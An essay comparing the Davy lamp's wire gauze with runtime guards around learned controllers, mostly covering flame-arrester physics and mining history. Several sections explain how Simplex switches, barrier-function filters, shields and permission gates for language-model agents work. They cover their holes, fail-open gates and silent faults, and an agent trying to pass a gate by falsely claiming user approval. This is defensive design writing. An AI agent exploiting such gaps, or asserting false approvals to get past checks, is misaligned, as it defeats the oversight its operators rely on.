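# Hidden damage in safety layers, from the Davy lamp gauze to the guards around learned controllers

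## What do a lamp gauze and a guard around a learned controller have in common?

A safety layer is a part of a machine meant to keep a hazard away from the things it could harm. An early example is the wire gauze of the Davy lamp, which the English chemist Humphry Davy described to the Royal Society in January 1816. The gauze kept the flame of a miner's lamp from igniting the gas in a coal mine. Engineers now build similar layers in software, around robots, aircraft and computer agents whose behaviour comes from machine learning. Both kinds of layer can lose a small piece and still look much the same. People often say that a single broken or rusted wire made the Davy lamp unsafe. Whether such small damage means that a safety layer has failed depends on how the layer works and on what "failed" means.

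Firedamp, the miners' name for the methane that seeps out of coal, explodes when it mixes with air in the right proportion and meets a flame. Davy wrote in *On the Fire-Damp of Coal Mines* (1815) that explosions in the collieries of northern England were becoming more frequent and more destructive. He thought ventilation had already done what it could, so he looked for a safer light and surrounded the flame with a cylinder of wire mesh. Air and firedamp pass in, and light passes out. The gas burns inside the cylinder, but the flame cannot pass through the small openings because the metal draws off too much of its heat. The coarsest mesh he had tried "with perfect safety" had 625 openings to the square inch, according to his *An Account of an Invention for Giving Light in Explosive Mixtures* (1816). A year later, in *Some Researches on Flame*, he called the material "permeable to light and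 air, but impermeable to flame".

### Why engineers guard a controller instead of proving it safe

A learned controller is a program that chooses actions by a rule it acquired in training rather than one a programmer wrote. It may be a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into robot movements, like the vision–language–action policies surveyed in *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026). It may also be a language model that plans a task and calls other software to carry it out.

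For large models, it is hard to prove that such a program never does anything dangerous. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons: proof methods scale badly to networks of that size, and it is hard to specify precisely what requirements open-ended behaviour should satisfy. Testing does not fill the gap where standards are strict. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) cites commercial aviation's threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure, about one in a billion flight hours, and a single aircraft would need more than 110,000 years to fly that long.

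Engineers therefore leave the controller unproved and verify a guard layer behind it instead. The guard is a non-learned component that checks each action and passes, changes or blocks it. It is simpler to verify because it does not have to fly well or finish the task. Hobbs and colleagues point out two further advantages: the proof gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and nobody has to repeat it when the controller changes. The second matters a good deal for learned software, where new versions arrive faster than anyone could recertify the whole system. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "separation" for this approach, in which the safety argument rests on the guard and the controller can be anything.

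How far to take that last phrase is a point on which the two papers differ in emphasis. Wan and colleagues prove a bound on the risk that stays the same even if someone swaps in a hostile controller halfway through a run. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guard should add to one's confidence in the controller and not replace it. I

f the guard is sound, the warning looks overcautious. Once the guard has a gap, the bound no longer applies, and the controller's own good behaviour may be all that stands between the gap and an accident.

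### Four kinds of guard

Simplex, a design from the 1990s, is a switch and the classic form of runtime assurance. A monitor watches an untrusted controller and hands over to a trusted controller or manoeuvre, called the fallback, when safety is threatened. In each cycle the learned controller proposes an action, and the monitor computes a safety margin for the current state and, in some designs, the proposed action. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the switching rule in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*. If the margin exceeds a set minimum, the proposed action goes through, and otherwise the fallback acts.

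The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still work. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. Engineers can work out the boundary of the recoverable states in advance, or the onboard computer can repeatedly simulate the fallback from the present state and switch when the simulated escape leaves too little margin. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses repeated simulation. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona and the aircraft went into a dive. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The untrusted controller in this case was a human, but that makes no difference to the design.

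A switch can be abrupt, like a car that only ever intervenes by braking as hard as it can. A safety filter, in the narrow sense, changes the proposed action only as much as is needed to keep the system in a safe set of states. At every step, it solves a small optimisation problem to find which of the actions that satisfy the safety condition is closest to the one proposed. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted motor racing, uses the term more broadly for any supervisory scheme that monitors a system and adjusts its planned actions, which would include Simplex.

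Shields suit controllers that pick from a list of separate actions, such as "turn left" or "wait". Their use with learned controllers goes back to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues. Engineers first write the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the simple example that a given action must not occur in three consecutive states. An algorithm then builds the shield from the requirement and a simplified model of the environment. The shield in effect holds a list of permitted actions for each situation, and if the controller picks any other action, the shield substitutes one that meets the requirement. The shield needs no access to the controller's internals, but it needs an approximate model of which actions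 are unsafe and when. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of their approach, and argue that it is unavoidable if the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment.

A permission gate does the same job for a software agent, a language model that acts by calling tools, for example to send a payment, delete a file or cancel an order. The gate sits between the request and the tool. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), each gate is a fixed function of the tool's name, the arguments of the call and the current contents of the database, and it returns either "allow" or "reject". If the agent tries to cancel an order that does not qualify for cancellation, the gate looks up the order and rejects the call. The tool never runs, and the agent receives the reason and can plan again. *Agentao* (2026) adds a third outcome, stopping to ask for confirmation.

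Much of the design effort goes into stopping the agent from getting past the gate with unsupported claims. In *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles a written policy into such rules, the gate takes facts only from real tool results and the user's messages, so it ignores an agent's statement that "the user has approved this transfer." The gate's position also matters. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a check that runs in the surrounding framework, outside the model, and holds every call until a decision comes back. It lists Cursor, Claude Code and LangChain among the products that have a suitable place for such a check.

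### A cart and a wall

The safety filter is the easiest of these to work through with numbers. Its usual mathematical tool is the control barrier function, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Control Barrier Functions*. One chooses a function h of the state x so that the safe set is exactly the set of states where

h(x) ≥ 0.

The value of h acts as a distance to the edge of safety. The filter then permits only those actions for which the rate of change of h satisfies

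dh/dt ≥ −α · h(x),

where α is a positive constant. (Ames and colleagues allow a more general increasing function in place of α · h. The linear form is a common choice, and *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses it too.) Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge, where h = 0, it may not fall at all. It follows that h(t) is at least h(0) · e^(−αt), which never reaches zero, so a system that starts inside the safe set stays there. Control theorists call this property forward invariance.

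Now take a cart on a straight track with a wall at x = 1 metre. Let the controller command the speed u directly, and let h = 1 − x, the distance left. As the cart moves forward h shrinks at rate u, so the condition becomes −u ≥ −α(1 − x), or

u ≤ α(1 − x).

The filter is a speed limit that tightens as the cart nears the wall. With α = 2 per second, the limit is 2 metres per second at x = 0, 1 at the halfway point, and 0.2 when 10 centimetres remain. If a badly trained controller constantly commands 1 metre per second, the filter changes nothing for the first half metre. After that, the filter holds the cart to the limit, and the remaining distance decays exponentially, to about 7 centimetres after one more second and about 9 millimetres after two, so the cart never touches the wall. The filter leaves commands to reverse unchanged anywhere on the track.

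The argument doesn't depend on how the controller came up with its request. Wan and colleagues have this separation in mind, and they show that Simplex, barrier-function filters and shields are special cases of one scheme. The guard determines a set of acceptable actions. A proposal inside the set goes ahead, and anything else triggers the fallback. Their guarantee requires that the set contain no unsafe action and that the controller have "no other channel to the actuator", the part that moves the machine.

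Davy stated a version of the second condition when he specified a gauze cylinder "having no apertures, except those of the gauze or safe apertures". The real likeness between the lamp and the software is that both are meant to stop one kind of thing at every opening. The lamp still lets air and light through, and the software still lets routine commands through.

Unlike the wires of a gauze, which do much the same work as each other, the rules in a permission gate can differ greatly in importance. In the tests in *Reason Less, Verify More*, the cancellation gate, one of four, accounted for most of the improvement in task success. The other three covered more of the policy but added little to task success on that mix of tasks.

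### Demands, holes and silent faults

A demand occurs when the guard layer must act to prevent harm. For the lamp, this happens when an explosive mixture of firedamp reaches the flame. For the cart, it happens when the controller commands a speed above the limit and the cart would hit the wall without the guard. Demands may be rare, and between them a useless guard can behave exactly like a working one.

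A hole is any state or action for which the guard layer permits what it was built to block. Breakage is one cause of holes, but a guard can also have them from the first day. The cart above can reach any speed instantly. If it instead has mass, and brakes that slow it by at most 1 metre per second every second, it needs v²/2 metres to stop from speed v. The same filter allows a speed of 2 metres per second at x = 0, where the cart would need 2 metres to stop and has only 1. No component has failed, but the function h is wrong for this cart. A correct one has to include the speed, as Hobbs and colleagues do in their treatment of a car and a wall.

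A silent fault removes protection and gives no sign of it in normal operation. Many faults are easy to notice, such as a filter that jams and blocks every command, which leaves the cart standing still. But if the filter stops enforcing its limit, a controller that stays within the limit anyway drives the cart exactly as before. Similarly, a miner can keep working by a lamp with a hole in its gauze as long as no firedamp arrives.

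Some designs allow this on purpose. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* are fail-open, which means that an agent's call goes through when a gate cannot complete its check. This keeps bugs in the gates from blocking legitimate work. If a gate crashes, the software records the error, but the fault goes unnoticed unless someone reads the record.

### Two claims inside one rule

A booklet of instructions for colliers from around 1840, *A Few Words on the Nature and Utility* of the Davy lamp, reproduced by the Northern Mine Research Society (NMRS), gives a strict version of the broken-wire rule. Its anonymous author told the men that with any hole wider than one twenty-fourth of an inch, "you might well go to work with a naked candle". This warning combines two claims that need different evidence.

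Damage to a lamp gauze or a controller's guard removes its guarantee. Before the damage, experiments or a proof could support the claim that no flame would pass, or that no command would drive the cart into the wall. Afterwards, the evidence no longer supports that claim without qualification, though a good deal of protection may remain. If the cart's filter fails only between x = 0.30 and x = 0.31, the original proof no longer covers the system, yet the filter still slows the cart before the wall. The booklet says that the lamp's efficiency is "entirely destroyed", which may well be right, since in an explosive mixture the burning gas fills the whole cylinder and reaches any hole. The same does not follow for guards in general.

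The other claim is that people should take the layer out of service. That decision also depends on things the first claim leaves out, including how often demands arrive, how much protection remains, whether a damaged guard can itself do harm, and what will replace it. A collier is safer if he exchanges a damaged lamp for a sound one, but he gains nothing by exchanging it for a candle, even according to the booklet.

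Auto GCAS has an explicit rule for this case. Its requirements, as Hobbs and colleagues summarise them, forbid an automatic recovery while a supporting subsystem has a known failure, because a faulty guard can be worse than none. With bad navigation data, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" above "prevent collisions". But the rule disables only the recovery manoeuvre and does not ground the aircraft, so the pilot may have to fly on without the protection. "Out of service" can thus mean switching off the guard or stopping the whole operation. If nobody has proved a learned controller safe, switching off only the guard leaves that controller running without one.

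## How does a wire gauze stop a flame, and what does one broken wire change?

Wikipedia gives the broken-wire claim without a citation, and a blog post, Sourcing Innovation's *Two Hundred Years Ago Today*, says the lamp became unsafe "as soon as a single wire broke or rusted". That would be literally true only if the openings in an undamaged gauze were already about as large as they could safely be. Experiments from Davy's time onwards give a fair idea of how much margin there was in the size of the openings.

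### How a small opening puts out a flame

A flame spreads through a gas because each burning layer heats the next until it ignites too. Firedamp ignites only at a high temperature, so a burning layer doesn't have to lose much heat before it can no longer light the next one. In Davy's 1815 experiments, neither charcoal at the strongest red heat nor an iron rod at an ordinary white heat could ignite an explosive mixture of firedamp, but barely glowing iron ignited hydrogen.

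Davy then sent explosions down narrow tubes. He used coal gas, which is made by heating coal and ignites more easily than firedamp. The flame took more than a second to travel through a foot of quarter-inch tube, and he could not make any mixture explode in a glass tube one-seventh of an inch across. A narrower tube has more wall relative to the amount of gas inside. Davy thought that the wall took so much heat from the first gas to burn that this gas could not ignite the rest. He found that fine wire gauze stopped explosions as well as long tubes did.

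His harshest test joined a glass vessel to a bladder, both full of the strongest explosive mixture, with a small piece of gauze between them. The openings in the gauze were 1/120 of an inch wide, about 0.2 mm. When he ignited the gas in the vessel with a spark, the gas in the bladder did not explode. Some of it then flowed back through the gauze and burned on the vessel side for several seconds with a murmuring noise, but the flame still did not pass through to the bladder.

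In this series, four glass tubes side by side stopped an explosion that a single tube of the same bore and length let through. Davy did not explain the difference, but a likely reason is that the single tube carried the whole blast, so the hot gas rushed through and had less time to cool. If so, a small hole in a lamp gauze is less dangerous than the same hole in a solid wall, because thousands of intact openings around it relieve the pressure.

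Davy also believed that metal worked better than glass because it conducts heat better, although he admitted that his metal and glass tubes were not equally smooth inside. Palmer later cast some doubt on this in *The Quenching of Flame by Perforated Sheeting and Block Flame Arresters*, finding no significant difference between brass and PVC plastic sheets. Presumably either material stays cold enough during the instant in which a flame passes. But gas can burn against the gauze of a miner's lamp for minutes at a time, so plastic would be unsuitable there.

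### Two limits for methane

Modern engineers describe the limit on opening size with two measurements, which for methane differ by a factor of three.

The quenching diameter is the diameter of the largest hole that stops a flame in still gas. In *The Measurement of Quenching Diameters* (1968), Grove drilled single holes in thin brass plates and let a flame burn above each one. He then cut off the gas supply and watched whether the flame flashed back through the hole, repeating the test 20 times for each hole, over a range of gas mixtures. He measured a quenching diameter of 0.139 inch (3.5 mm) for methane in air.

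The maximum experimental safe gap comes from a rougher test, meant for the casings of electrical machines. Researchers explode gas inside a two-part metal vessel and look for the widest gap between the parts that never lets the explosion ignite the gas outside. Electropedia's *maximum experimental safe gap* (2020) specifies a joint 25 mm wide, the distance the hot gas must travel between the metal faces. For methane, Phillips's *A Comparison of 'Standard' Methods* (1987) lists a gap of 1.14 mm, with other determinations at 1.15 and 1.17 mm.

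Grove attributes most of the difference to pressure. In his own test, the flame burned back into still gas. In the safe-gap test, the explosion forces hot gas out through the opening, and that gas can start a new fire even if the opening has put out the flame. Phillips (1972) showed this with high-speed photographs in *Theory of Suppression of Explosions by Narrow Gaps*. In a mixture he had adjusted so that the gas outside ignited about half the time, the new flame first appeared about 50 mm beyond the opening. The jet of hot gas draws in cold gas as it travels, and it ignites if its own burning heats it faster than the cold gas cools it.

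Neither the safe gap nor the quenching diameter is a limit for gauze. The safe gap assumes 25 mm of metal on both sides, but a lamp gauze is less than 1 mm thick, so an opening in it is not safe just because it is smaller than 1.14 mm. The quenching diameter assumes that nothing drives the flame. Phillips and Pritchard, in *Performance Requirements of Flame Arresters in Practical Applications*, report that a good gauze needs a mesh substantially smaller than the quenching distance, and that gauzes generally stop only flames slower than about 10 metres per second.

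The size of opening at which a gauze fails depends on the speed of the flame. Palmer (1957), in *The Fundamental Study of Flame Arresters*, mounted gauzes in a tube and found that the fastest flame a single gauze could stop was roughly inversely proportional to the width of its mesh. Doubling the mesh width therefore roughly halves the maximum flame speed. Enlarging an opening reduces the safety margin, but the gauze may still stop slower flames.

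### Hot gauze and moving air

*Farther Experiments on the Combustion of Explosive Mixtures Confined by Wire-Gauze*, which Davy read to the Royal Society in January 1816, describes his search for the coarsest usable gauze. The results also appear in his 1818 book, *On the Safety Lamp for Preventing Explosions in Mines*. Brass gauze with ten openings to the inch stopped an explosion of coal gas while the gauze was cool, but failed as soon as its top became hot or when it was moved quickly sideways. Gauze with fourteen openings to the inch did not fail however hard it was shaken, and it held until it was strongly red hot. An iron gauze with 240 openings to the square inch behaved much the same when heated. One with 24 openings to the inch appeared safe throughout.

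Hot wire absorbs less heat from the gas passing it. Davy did not notice this effect in 1815, when repeated explosions warmed his tubes and gauzes, and he reasoned that a few degrees were small compared with the temperature of a flame. He expected a large rise to matter, and with the coarse gauzes it did.

In a mine, firedamp burning inside the lamp heats the gauze, but that heat alone did not make a gauze of the proper mesh fail. According to Thomas (2015), in *Sir Humphry Davy and the coal miners of the world*, John Buddle of the Wallsend Colliery hung one of the first lamps in his mine and watched it glow red hot without causing an explosion. A strong draught is more dangerous because it blows the flame against one side of the gauze. Thomas writes that Davy recognised that a current of six to seven feet per second (about 2 metres per second) could heat the gauze enough for the lamp to cause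 an explosion. Some later lamps had shields against the draught, or a second gauze cylinder. If a miner had only a single-gauze lamp and saw it heating up near a jet of gas, Davy recommended that he turn his back to the current and shelter the lamp with his body.

Moving air can also push burning gas straight through the openings. In *The Relative Safety of Brass, Copper and Steel Gauzes*, a US Bureau of Mines report, Iilsley and Hooker (1920) put the air speed for this at several hundred feet per minute, the same range as Davy's figure. They added that a properly designed gauze should still cool the gas enough to prevent an ignition outside the lamp.

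The Bureau later received reports of explosions that people blamed on correctly assembled lamps, mostly at working faces where the air moved slowly. Overheated gauze was the suspected cause. Gleim, Hooker and Guest (1929) write in *A Study Of Gauze Heating In Miners Flame Safety Lamps* that the Bureau had until then checked only whether each lamp passed its tests, not by how much. They set out to measure gauze temperatures with thermocouples, and believed that nobody had tried this before. A lamp that passes narrowly has little safety margin if a wire breaks, and a pass result alone doesn't identify those lamps.

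### What a missing wire does to the mesh

By 1914 British lamps used a fairly standard gauze. A lamp specification printed that May in the trade journal The Colliery Guardian (1914) called for steel wire of at least 28 gauge, about 0.376 mm thick, and 784 openings to the square inch. That is 28 wires to the inch in each direction. The wires are 25.4 / 28 = 0.907 mm apart from centre to centre, so each opening is a square with sides of

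0.907 − 0.376 = 0.53 mm.

A wire that merely snaps, with both ends staying where they were, hardly changes this. The hole grows when a piece of wire goes missing or bends away. If the piece between two neighbouring openings is gone, they merge into a single hole of the same height, with a length of

0.53 + 0.376 + 0.53 = 1.44 mm.

If the same wire is missing over many crossings, the gauze has a row of such holes, like the gaps in a ladder, because the cross wires still span the space. The holes join into a continuous slot 1.44 mm wide only if rust or a blow removes the cross wires too. If all four pieces of wire that meet at one crossing are missing, the hole is a square with sides of 1.44 mm.

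Hydraulic diameter, four times the area of an opening divided by its perimeter, is a common measure for comparing openings of different shapes. Phillips and Pritchard give it for the triangular channels in another type of flame barrier. It equals the side length for a square and twice the width for a long slot, where the gas touches metal on only two sides. The table gives the hydraulic diameter for the damaged gauze, Davy's coarse gauzes, and the coarsest gauze in a set of British trials reported in 1931.

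| Opening | Size (mm) | Hydraulic diameter (mm) | Result with the whole gauze at this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gauze, intact | 0.53 × 0.53 | 0.53 | |
| Davy, 24 to the inch | 0.55 × 0.55 | 0.55 | Appeared safe throughout (coal gas) |
| Standard gauze, one piece of wire missing | 0.53 × 1.44 | 0.78 | |
| Davy, 240 to the square inch | 1.00 × 1.00 | 1.00 | Safe until strongly red hot (coal gas) |
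| 1931 trials, 16 to the inch | about 1.2 × 1.2 | about 1.2 | Stopped every explosion (firedamp) |
| Davy, 14 to the inch | 1.31 × 1.31 | 1.31 | Safe until strongly red hot (coal gas) |
| Standard gauze, one crossing missing | 1.44 × 1.44 | 1.44 | |
| Davy, 10 to the inch | 2.03 × 2.03 | 2.03 | Safe only while cool and still (coal gas) |
| Standard gauze, long slot | 1.44 wide | about 2.9 | |

The researchers in the 1931 trials wanted a more open gauze so that the lamp would give more light. They filled a lamp with the most explosive mixture of firedamp and air and ignited it with an electric spark. Gauzes with 20, 18 and even 16 wires to the inch stopped the explosion in every trial. If the wire was as thick as in the standard gauze, as assumed in the table, every opening in the 16-wire gauze was larger in area than the hole left by one missing piece of wire, and more than twice as wide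 as the narrowest part of that hole.

So one missing piece of wire probably reduces the safety margin without letting an explosion through, at least in still gas and with a gauze that is not too hot. Davy described a version of his lamp with a perforated copper cylinder whose slots could be up to 1/16 of an inch long and 1/30 wide (about 1.6 by 0.85 mm), which is longer and wider than the hole left by the missing piece.

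The comparison is far from exact. Davy's wires were thicker than those of the standard gauze and gave the gas more metal to pass, which makes the coarse meshes look safer than they would with standard wire. His coal gas, however, was a more severe test than firedamp. A run of trials without an ignition also does not establish a very low risk. Grove notes that the gap giving million-to-one odds against an ignition is only about three-quarters as wide as the widest gap that allows none in 20 attempts.

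The missing piece of wire looks most worrying when the gauze is red hot. In Davy's trials, a 0.55 mm opening was safe throughout and a 1.00 mm opening failed when strongly red hot, so heat begins to matter at some size between them. The damaged opening, at 0.78 mm, could be above or below that size. If Palmer's inverse rule applies to a single enlarged hole, the fastest flame this hole can stop would be about two-thirds as fast as the fastest the intact mesh can stop.

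Larger damage is worse. A missing crossing leaves a hole bigger than any opening in the 16-wire gauze. The long slot is wider than methane's safe gap even for a joint 25 mm deep, and a gauze has almost no depth, so the slot would be unlikely to stop an explosion under pressure.

### Undamaged gauzes that let the flame through

An intact gauze could fail too. *Experimental Research Work on Safety Lamps* (Wheeler, January 1914) describes experiments by M. J. Burgess to test whether a large lamp was as safe as a small one. He used brass cylinders 3 inches in diameter, closed at one end, with discs of gauze stretched across the other. He filled a cylinder with an explosive mixture and set it off with a spark 1 inch from the closed end. In some trials he watched the gauze in a darkened room. Methane gave only a faint glow, which may not have been a flame that could ignite gas, so in doubtful cases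 he added a glass cylinder full of the same mixture beyond the gauze to see if it exploded.

With methane at its most explosive, about 10 per cent in air, a single gauze 2 inches from the spark stopped the flame, but at 3 inches the flame passed through. Two gauzes stopped it at distances up to 9 inches, whether they touched or sat up to half an inch apart. At 12 inches, even two gauzes in contact sometimes let a small flame through. Burgess repeated each methane experiment four or five times.

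The gauze was the same at 2 inches as at 3, so the difference must come from the flame, which at 3 inches had travelled farther and had more burning gas behind it. An ordinary miner's lamp had up to about 3 inches between the wick and the bottom of the gauze chimney. On these figures, such a lamp with only one gauze was close to the limit even with every wire in place.

That is hard to reconcile with the 1931 lamp, in which a much coarser gauze stopped every explosion. The difference may come from the cylinders, where the whole force of the explosion had to leave through a flat disc at the end. In a real lamp, as Wheeler pointed out, the pressure starts to escape as soon as the flame reaches the bottom of the chimney, though he did not think this slowed the flame much, particularly in a lamp with a bonnet, the metal shield around the gauze. The 1931 lamp may also have had two gauzes, as many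 did by then, in which case its results are weaker evidence about a single gauze with a hole in it.

Wheeler also warned against judging lamps by tests with coal gas. At 6 inches, two gauzes in contact stopped a coal-gas flame, but separating them by two-thousandths of an inch let a small flame through. A methane flame at 6 inches did not pass through any two-gauze arrangement. Davy's failures with coarse mesh may therefore make it seem less safe against firedamp than it is.

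If a wire breaks in one gauze of a two-gauze lamp, the lamp should still be at least as safe as a single-gauze lamp, as long as the other gauze is intact. Burgess's figures show how much less safe a single-gauze lamp could be than one with two. The protection a second layer adds when both layers can have faults needs a separate calculation.

### Tests on damaged gauze

All of this is inferred from the behaviour of whole gauzes, not damaged ones. The Colliery Guardian (October 1914) reported a talk by a Mr Hailwood about tests on damaged gauzes. He said other experimenters had pricked a fair-sized hole in a gauze, aimed a jet of gas at it, and got an ignition. Hailwood placed a lighted lamp in a chamber with various mixtures of gas and air, using a gauze with a defect that would let the flame ignite a jet. The gas outside the lamp did not ignite. He also reported that lamps had been severely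 crushed in highly explosive mixtures without igniting them.

Hailwood had several explanations. The bonnet spreads out any gas that comes in, so a jet would rarely hit a small hole directly. In lamps that take in air at the middle, carbon dioxide from the flame fills the upper part of the gauze, which also gets the most wear. Gas at about 7 per cent puts out the wick, so the miner loses his light and leaves. He conceded that a lamp with its air inlet below the glass might behave differently.

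This evidence calls for caution, partly because Hailwood was promoting an oil lamp that bore his name against the electric lamps that collieries had begun to buy. The account of his trial mentions only "a certain defect" and doesn't give the size of the hole or the number of trials. The chairman of the meeting said he had many criticisms, and postponed the discussion until November.

The two results are still consistent. A jet aimed at the hole feeds a flame there and heats the surrounding wires, much as a draught does in a mine, so the trial without a jet was a milder test of the damaged gauze. The pricked-hole trials prove that a hole in a gauze can cause an ignition, and Hailwood's trial, if he reported it fairly, shows that it doesn't always do so.

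### How far the single-wire claim holds

Taken literally, the claim is stronger than this evidence supports. A snapped wire whose ends stay in place leaves the mesh nearly unchanged, and one missing piece of wire leaves a hole smaller than openings that stopped the flame in trials. The claim is much closer to the truth for a lamp with a single gauze in a strong current of gas, because heat and draught have already used up much of the safety margin that a broken wire reduces. It is also about right for a break that has grown into a slot.

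Davy did set a rule as strict as the popular one, but it applied to the solid body of the lamp, in which "no aperture, however small" should exist. The colliers' booklet was a little more lenient, since its limit for a hole works out at 1.06 mm. The hole left by one missing piece of wire is half as wide as that limit and a third longer, so it breaks the rule if measured by length but not by width. A miner underground could measure neither the hole nor the speed of the next gust, so a stricter rule than the physics requires may have suited him well enough.

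Rust is more to blame than the saying suggests. If it halves the thickness of every wire, every opening in the gauze widens from 0.53 to 0.72 mm, which is nearly the hydraulic diameter of the hole left by a missing piece of wire. The gauze also loses three-quarters of the metal that should absorb the heat, even though no wire has broken.

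## What did mines learn about finding damaged lamps?

Within a few years of the lamp's invention, some collieries had a routine for finding damaged gauzes. Davy's 1818 book describes how one steady man took charge of all the lamps, in a cabin in a safe part of the mine. He set aside any lamp with even slight damage to its gauze and locked the others so that only he could open them. During the day he walked among the workmen with spares. People were slow to learn how much this routine missed, partly because explosions tended to kill those who could have explained them.

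### Early confidence and the death toll

The first trials went well. The clergyman John Hodgson, whose parish had lost 92 men and boys in an explosion in 1812, took lamps down the nearby Hebburn colliery on 9 January 1816. James (2015), in *Safety Underground*, calls the test entirely successful. Soon afterwards, in a statement that Davy reprinted, John Buddle reported that several hundred lamps had been in daily use for ten months in the collieries he supervised without causing an accident by fire. At Whitehaven in Cumberland, firedamp burst from the floor of a tunnel while the ventilation was obstructed, and nearly all the air there became explosive. The manager told Davy that the men had light from their lamps throughout, with "the most perfect safety".

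Over the next thirty years, firedamp explosions killed 137 people in the Whitehaven pits. The pits had safety lamps, but nobody knows how many of the deaths a lamp caused. The manager had also written that his men used the lamp only in leading workings and trial tunnels, because the rest of the mine had good ventilation, so they presumably worked by naked lights elsewhere. Two explosions in Cumberland pits, in 1838 and 1839, began when men did safety checks with a naked flame.

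The national figures have similar problems. *Coal Mines Inspection*, a history of British mining law, reports that in 1835 a Select Committee of the House of Commons counted 447 deaths in the 18 years before the lamp and 538 in the 18 years after, a rise of one-fifth. The committee admitted that it had failed to get accurate numbers, and many counties had sent none. The comparison is probably also biased against the lamp. Coroners seldom held inquests on colliery deaths until campaigners in the north-east took up the matter in 1813 and 1814. Inquests then became common just before the lamp arrived, so later deaths were more likely to be recorded.

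Coal output was growing too. James reports that deaths per million tons in the north-east rose steeply before 1815 and fell just as steeply afterwards. They then declined slowly, except in 1844, when an explosion at Haswell killed 95. Deaths per ton are an imperfect measure of a miner's risk, since the figure also falls if each man digs more coal, but the trend counts against the claim that the lamp made mining more dangerous.

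Buddle gave the House of Lords his own explanation in 1829. In *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee*, he says that loss of life had stayed about the same over 34 years, and that the lamp had been in use for a little under half of that time. (*Coal Mines Inspection* says he reported an increase, but the transcript does not support this.) He thought the lamp had prevented accidents but had also allowed owners to work mines they could not otherwise have opened. The only earlier substitute for a naked flame was the steel mill, a hand-turned wheel that struck sparks from flint. It gave little light, tired out two men working in turns, and could ignite some mixtures of gas.

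Both effects can be large and still nearly cancel. Suppose the lamp cut the hourly chance of an explosion in a gassy working to a tenth, and men then spent twelve times as many hours in such places. Deaths would rise by a fifth, as they did in the committee's figures, even though each hour in gas had become much safer. The sizes of the two effects are invented here, but they show why a death toll alone can't measure how well a safety layer works, because the toll also depends on how often the layer is needed.

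### Two explosions at Wallsend

A hole in a gauze caused an explosion at Wallsend in August 1818. Two men and two boys were working in an explosive mixture when one of the men accidentally put out his lamp. He sent a boy to relight it in a safe part of the mine. Hurrying back, the boy fell with the lamp onto the corner of an iron rail plate. The corner burst a hole in the gauze, and the gas exploded at once, killing all four. Shropshire Caving & Mining Club's *Wallsend Colliery Explosion* reprints an account that calls this the only explosion known to have started at a Davy lamp.

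The accident is consistent with the physics of a large hole in a single gauze. It provides little evidence about a broken wire that nobody has noticed, because the lamp was apparently sound when the boy set out, and even the best lamp keeper could not have found the damage beforehand.

On 18 June 1835, while the Select Committee was sitting, another explosion at Wallsend killed 102 men and boys. According to Co-Curate's *Wallsend Colliery Disaster 1835*, the under-viewer, a deputy manager, had inspected the colliery that morning and considered it perfectly safe. Investigators traced the explosion to a spot where two men were blasting down the roof of a passage. The Northern Mine Research Society's *Wallsend* says the men had permission to use naked lights there, near doors that closed off a very gassy part of the mine. An account from that year, quoted in Newcastle University's *Mining*,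 describes gas seeping through cracks in a door and catching fire at a candle. The jury, however, found no evidence of how or where the explosion began.

People later cited the disaster as one that had happened in a mine with safety lamps, which was true, but nothing in the investigation pointed to a damaged lamp. The lamps probably played a less direct part. The men were in the Bensham seam, which the colliery could not have worked without lamps. Buddle considered the seam dangerous, and one candle in the wrong place was enough to cause an explosion there.

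### Causes that the accounts run together

Accounts of the lamp's failures often group damaged gauze together with draughts, misuse and greater exposure to gas. Inspecting a gauze can reveal damage, but it doesn't address the other three causes.

Davy knew that a strong draught could make an intact lamp ignite the gas outside, but many people in the trade did not. One witness told a parliamentary committee that he had been "very much among mines" but had never heard of the danger until Buddle mentioned it in the committee room. The Spectator's *Report of the South Shields Committee on Accidents in Coal Mines* quoted him in 1843 and suggested looking in Davy's own writings. Tests by a scientific witness showed that a miner walking at a normal pace against the ordinary air current needed a shield on his lamp. Most lamps had none, but an inspector would have passed them because their gauzes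 had no defects.

Managers preferred to blame accidents on misuse of the lamp. Buddle told Davy that workmen's carelessness had caused every accident since the lamp's introduction. Some of that carelessness had a practical cause. Early lamps went out easily in moving air, and a miner might then have to walk as far as three miles to a lamp shop. Murray and Silvestre point out in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900* that he could avoid the walk by relighting the lamp where he stood, possibly in gas.

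A safer lamp could make this temptation worse. The 1835 committee had every known lamp tested in a London laboratory, and gas exploded in all except one made by Upton and Roberts. Five years later, no northern mine had adopted it. The South Shields Committee, a group of local gentlemen who studied mine accidents after an explosion at the St Hilda pit in 1839, found out why. In one pit the lamp went out if someone carried it at walking pace, and a breath through its lower holes could extinguish it. The committee feared that miners would tamper with it to keep it alight and end up in more danger than with an ordinary gauze lamp.

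The same committee thought the worst mistake was trusting any lamp so much. The Spectator quotes it as saying that mines had relied on lamps "beyond all reasonable bounds" and had comparatively neglected ventilation, which mattered far more. One colliery ventilated at least seventy miles of passages through a single shaft less than 14 feet across. The committee wrote that the smallest error in such a mine could cause a disaster, and its examples included a boy asleep at his ventilation door, a heated lamp, a broken wire and a sudden burst of gas. In 1826 an eight-year-old at Jarrow left a ventilation door open, gas built up, and the explosion killed 34 people.

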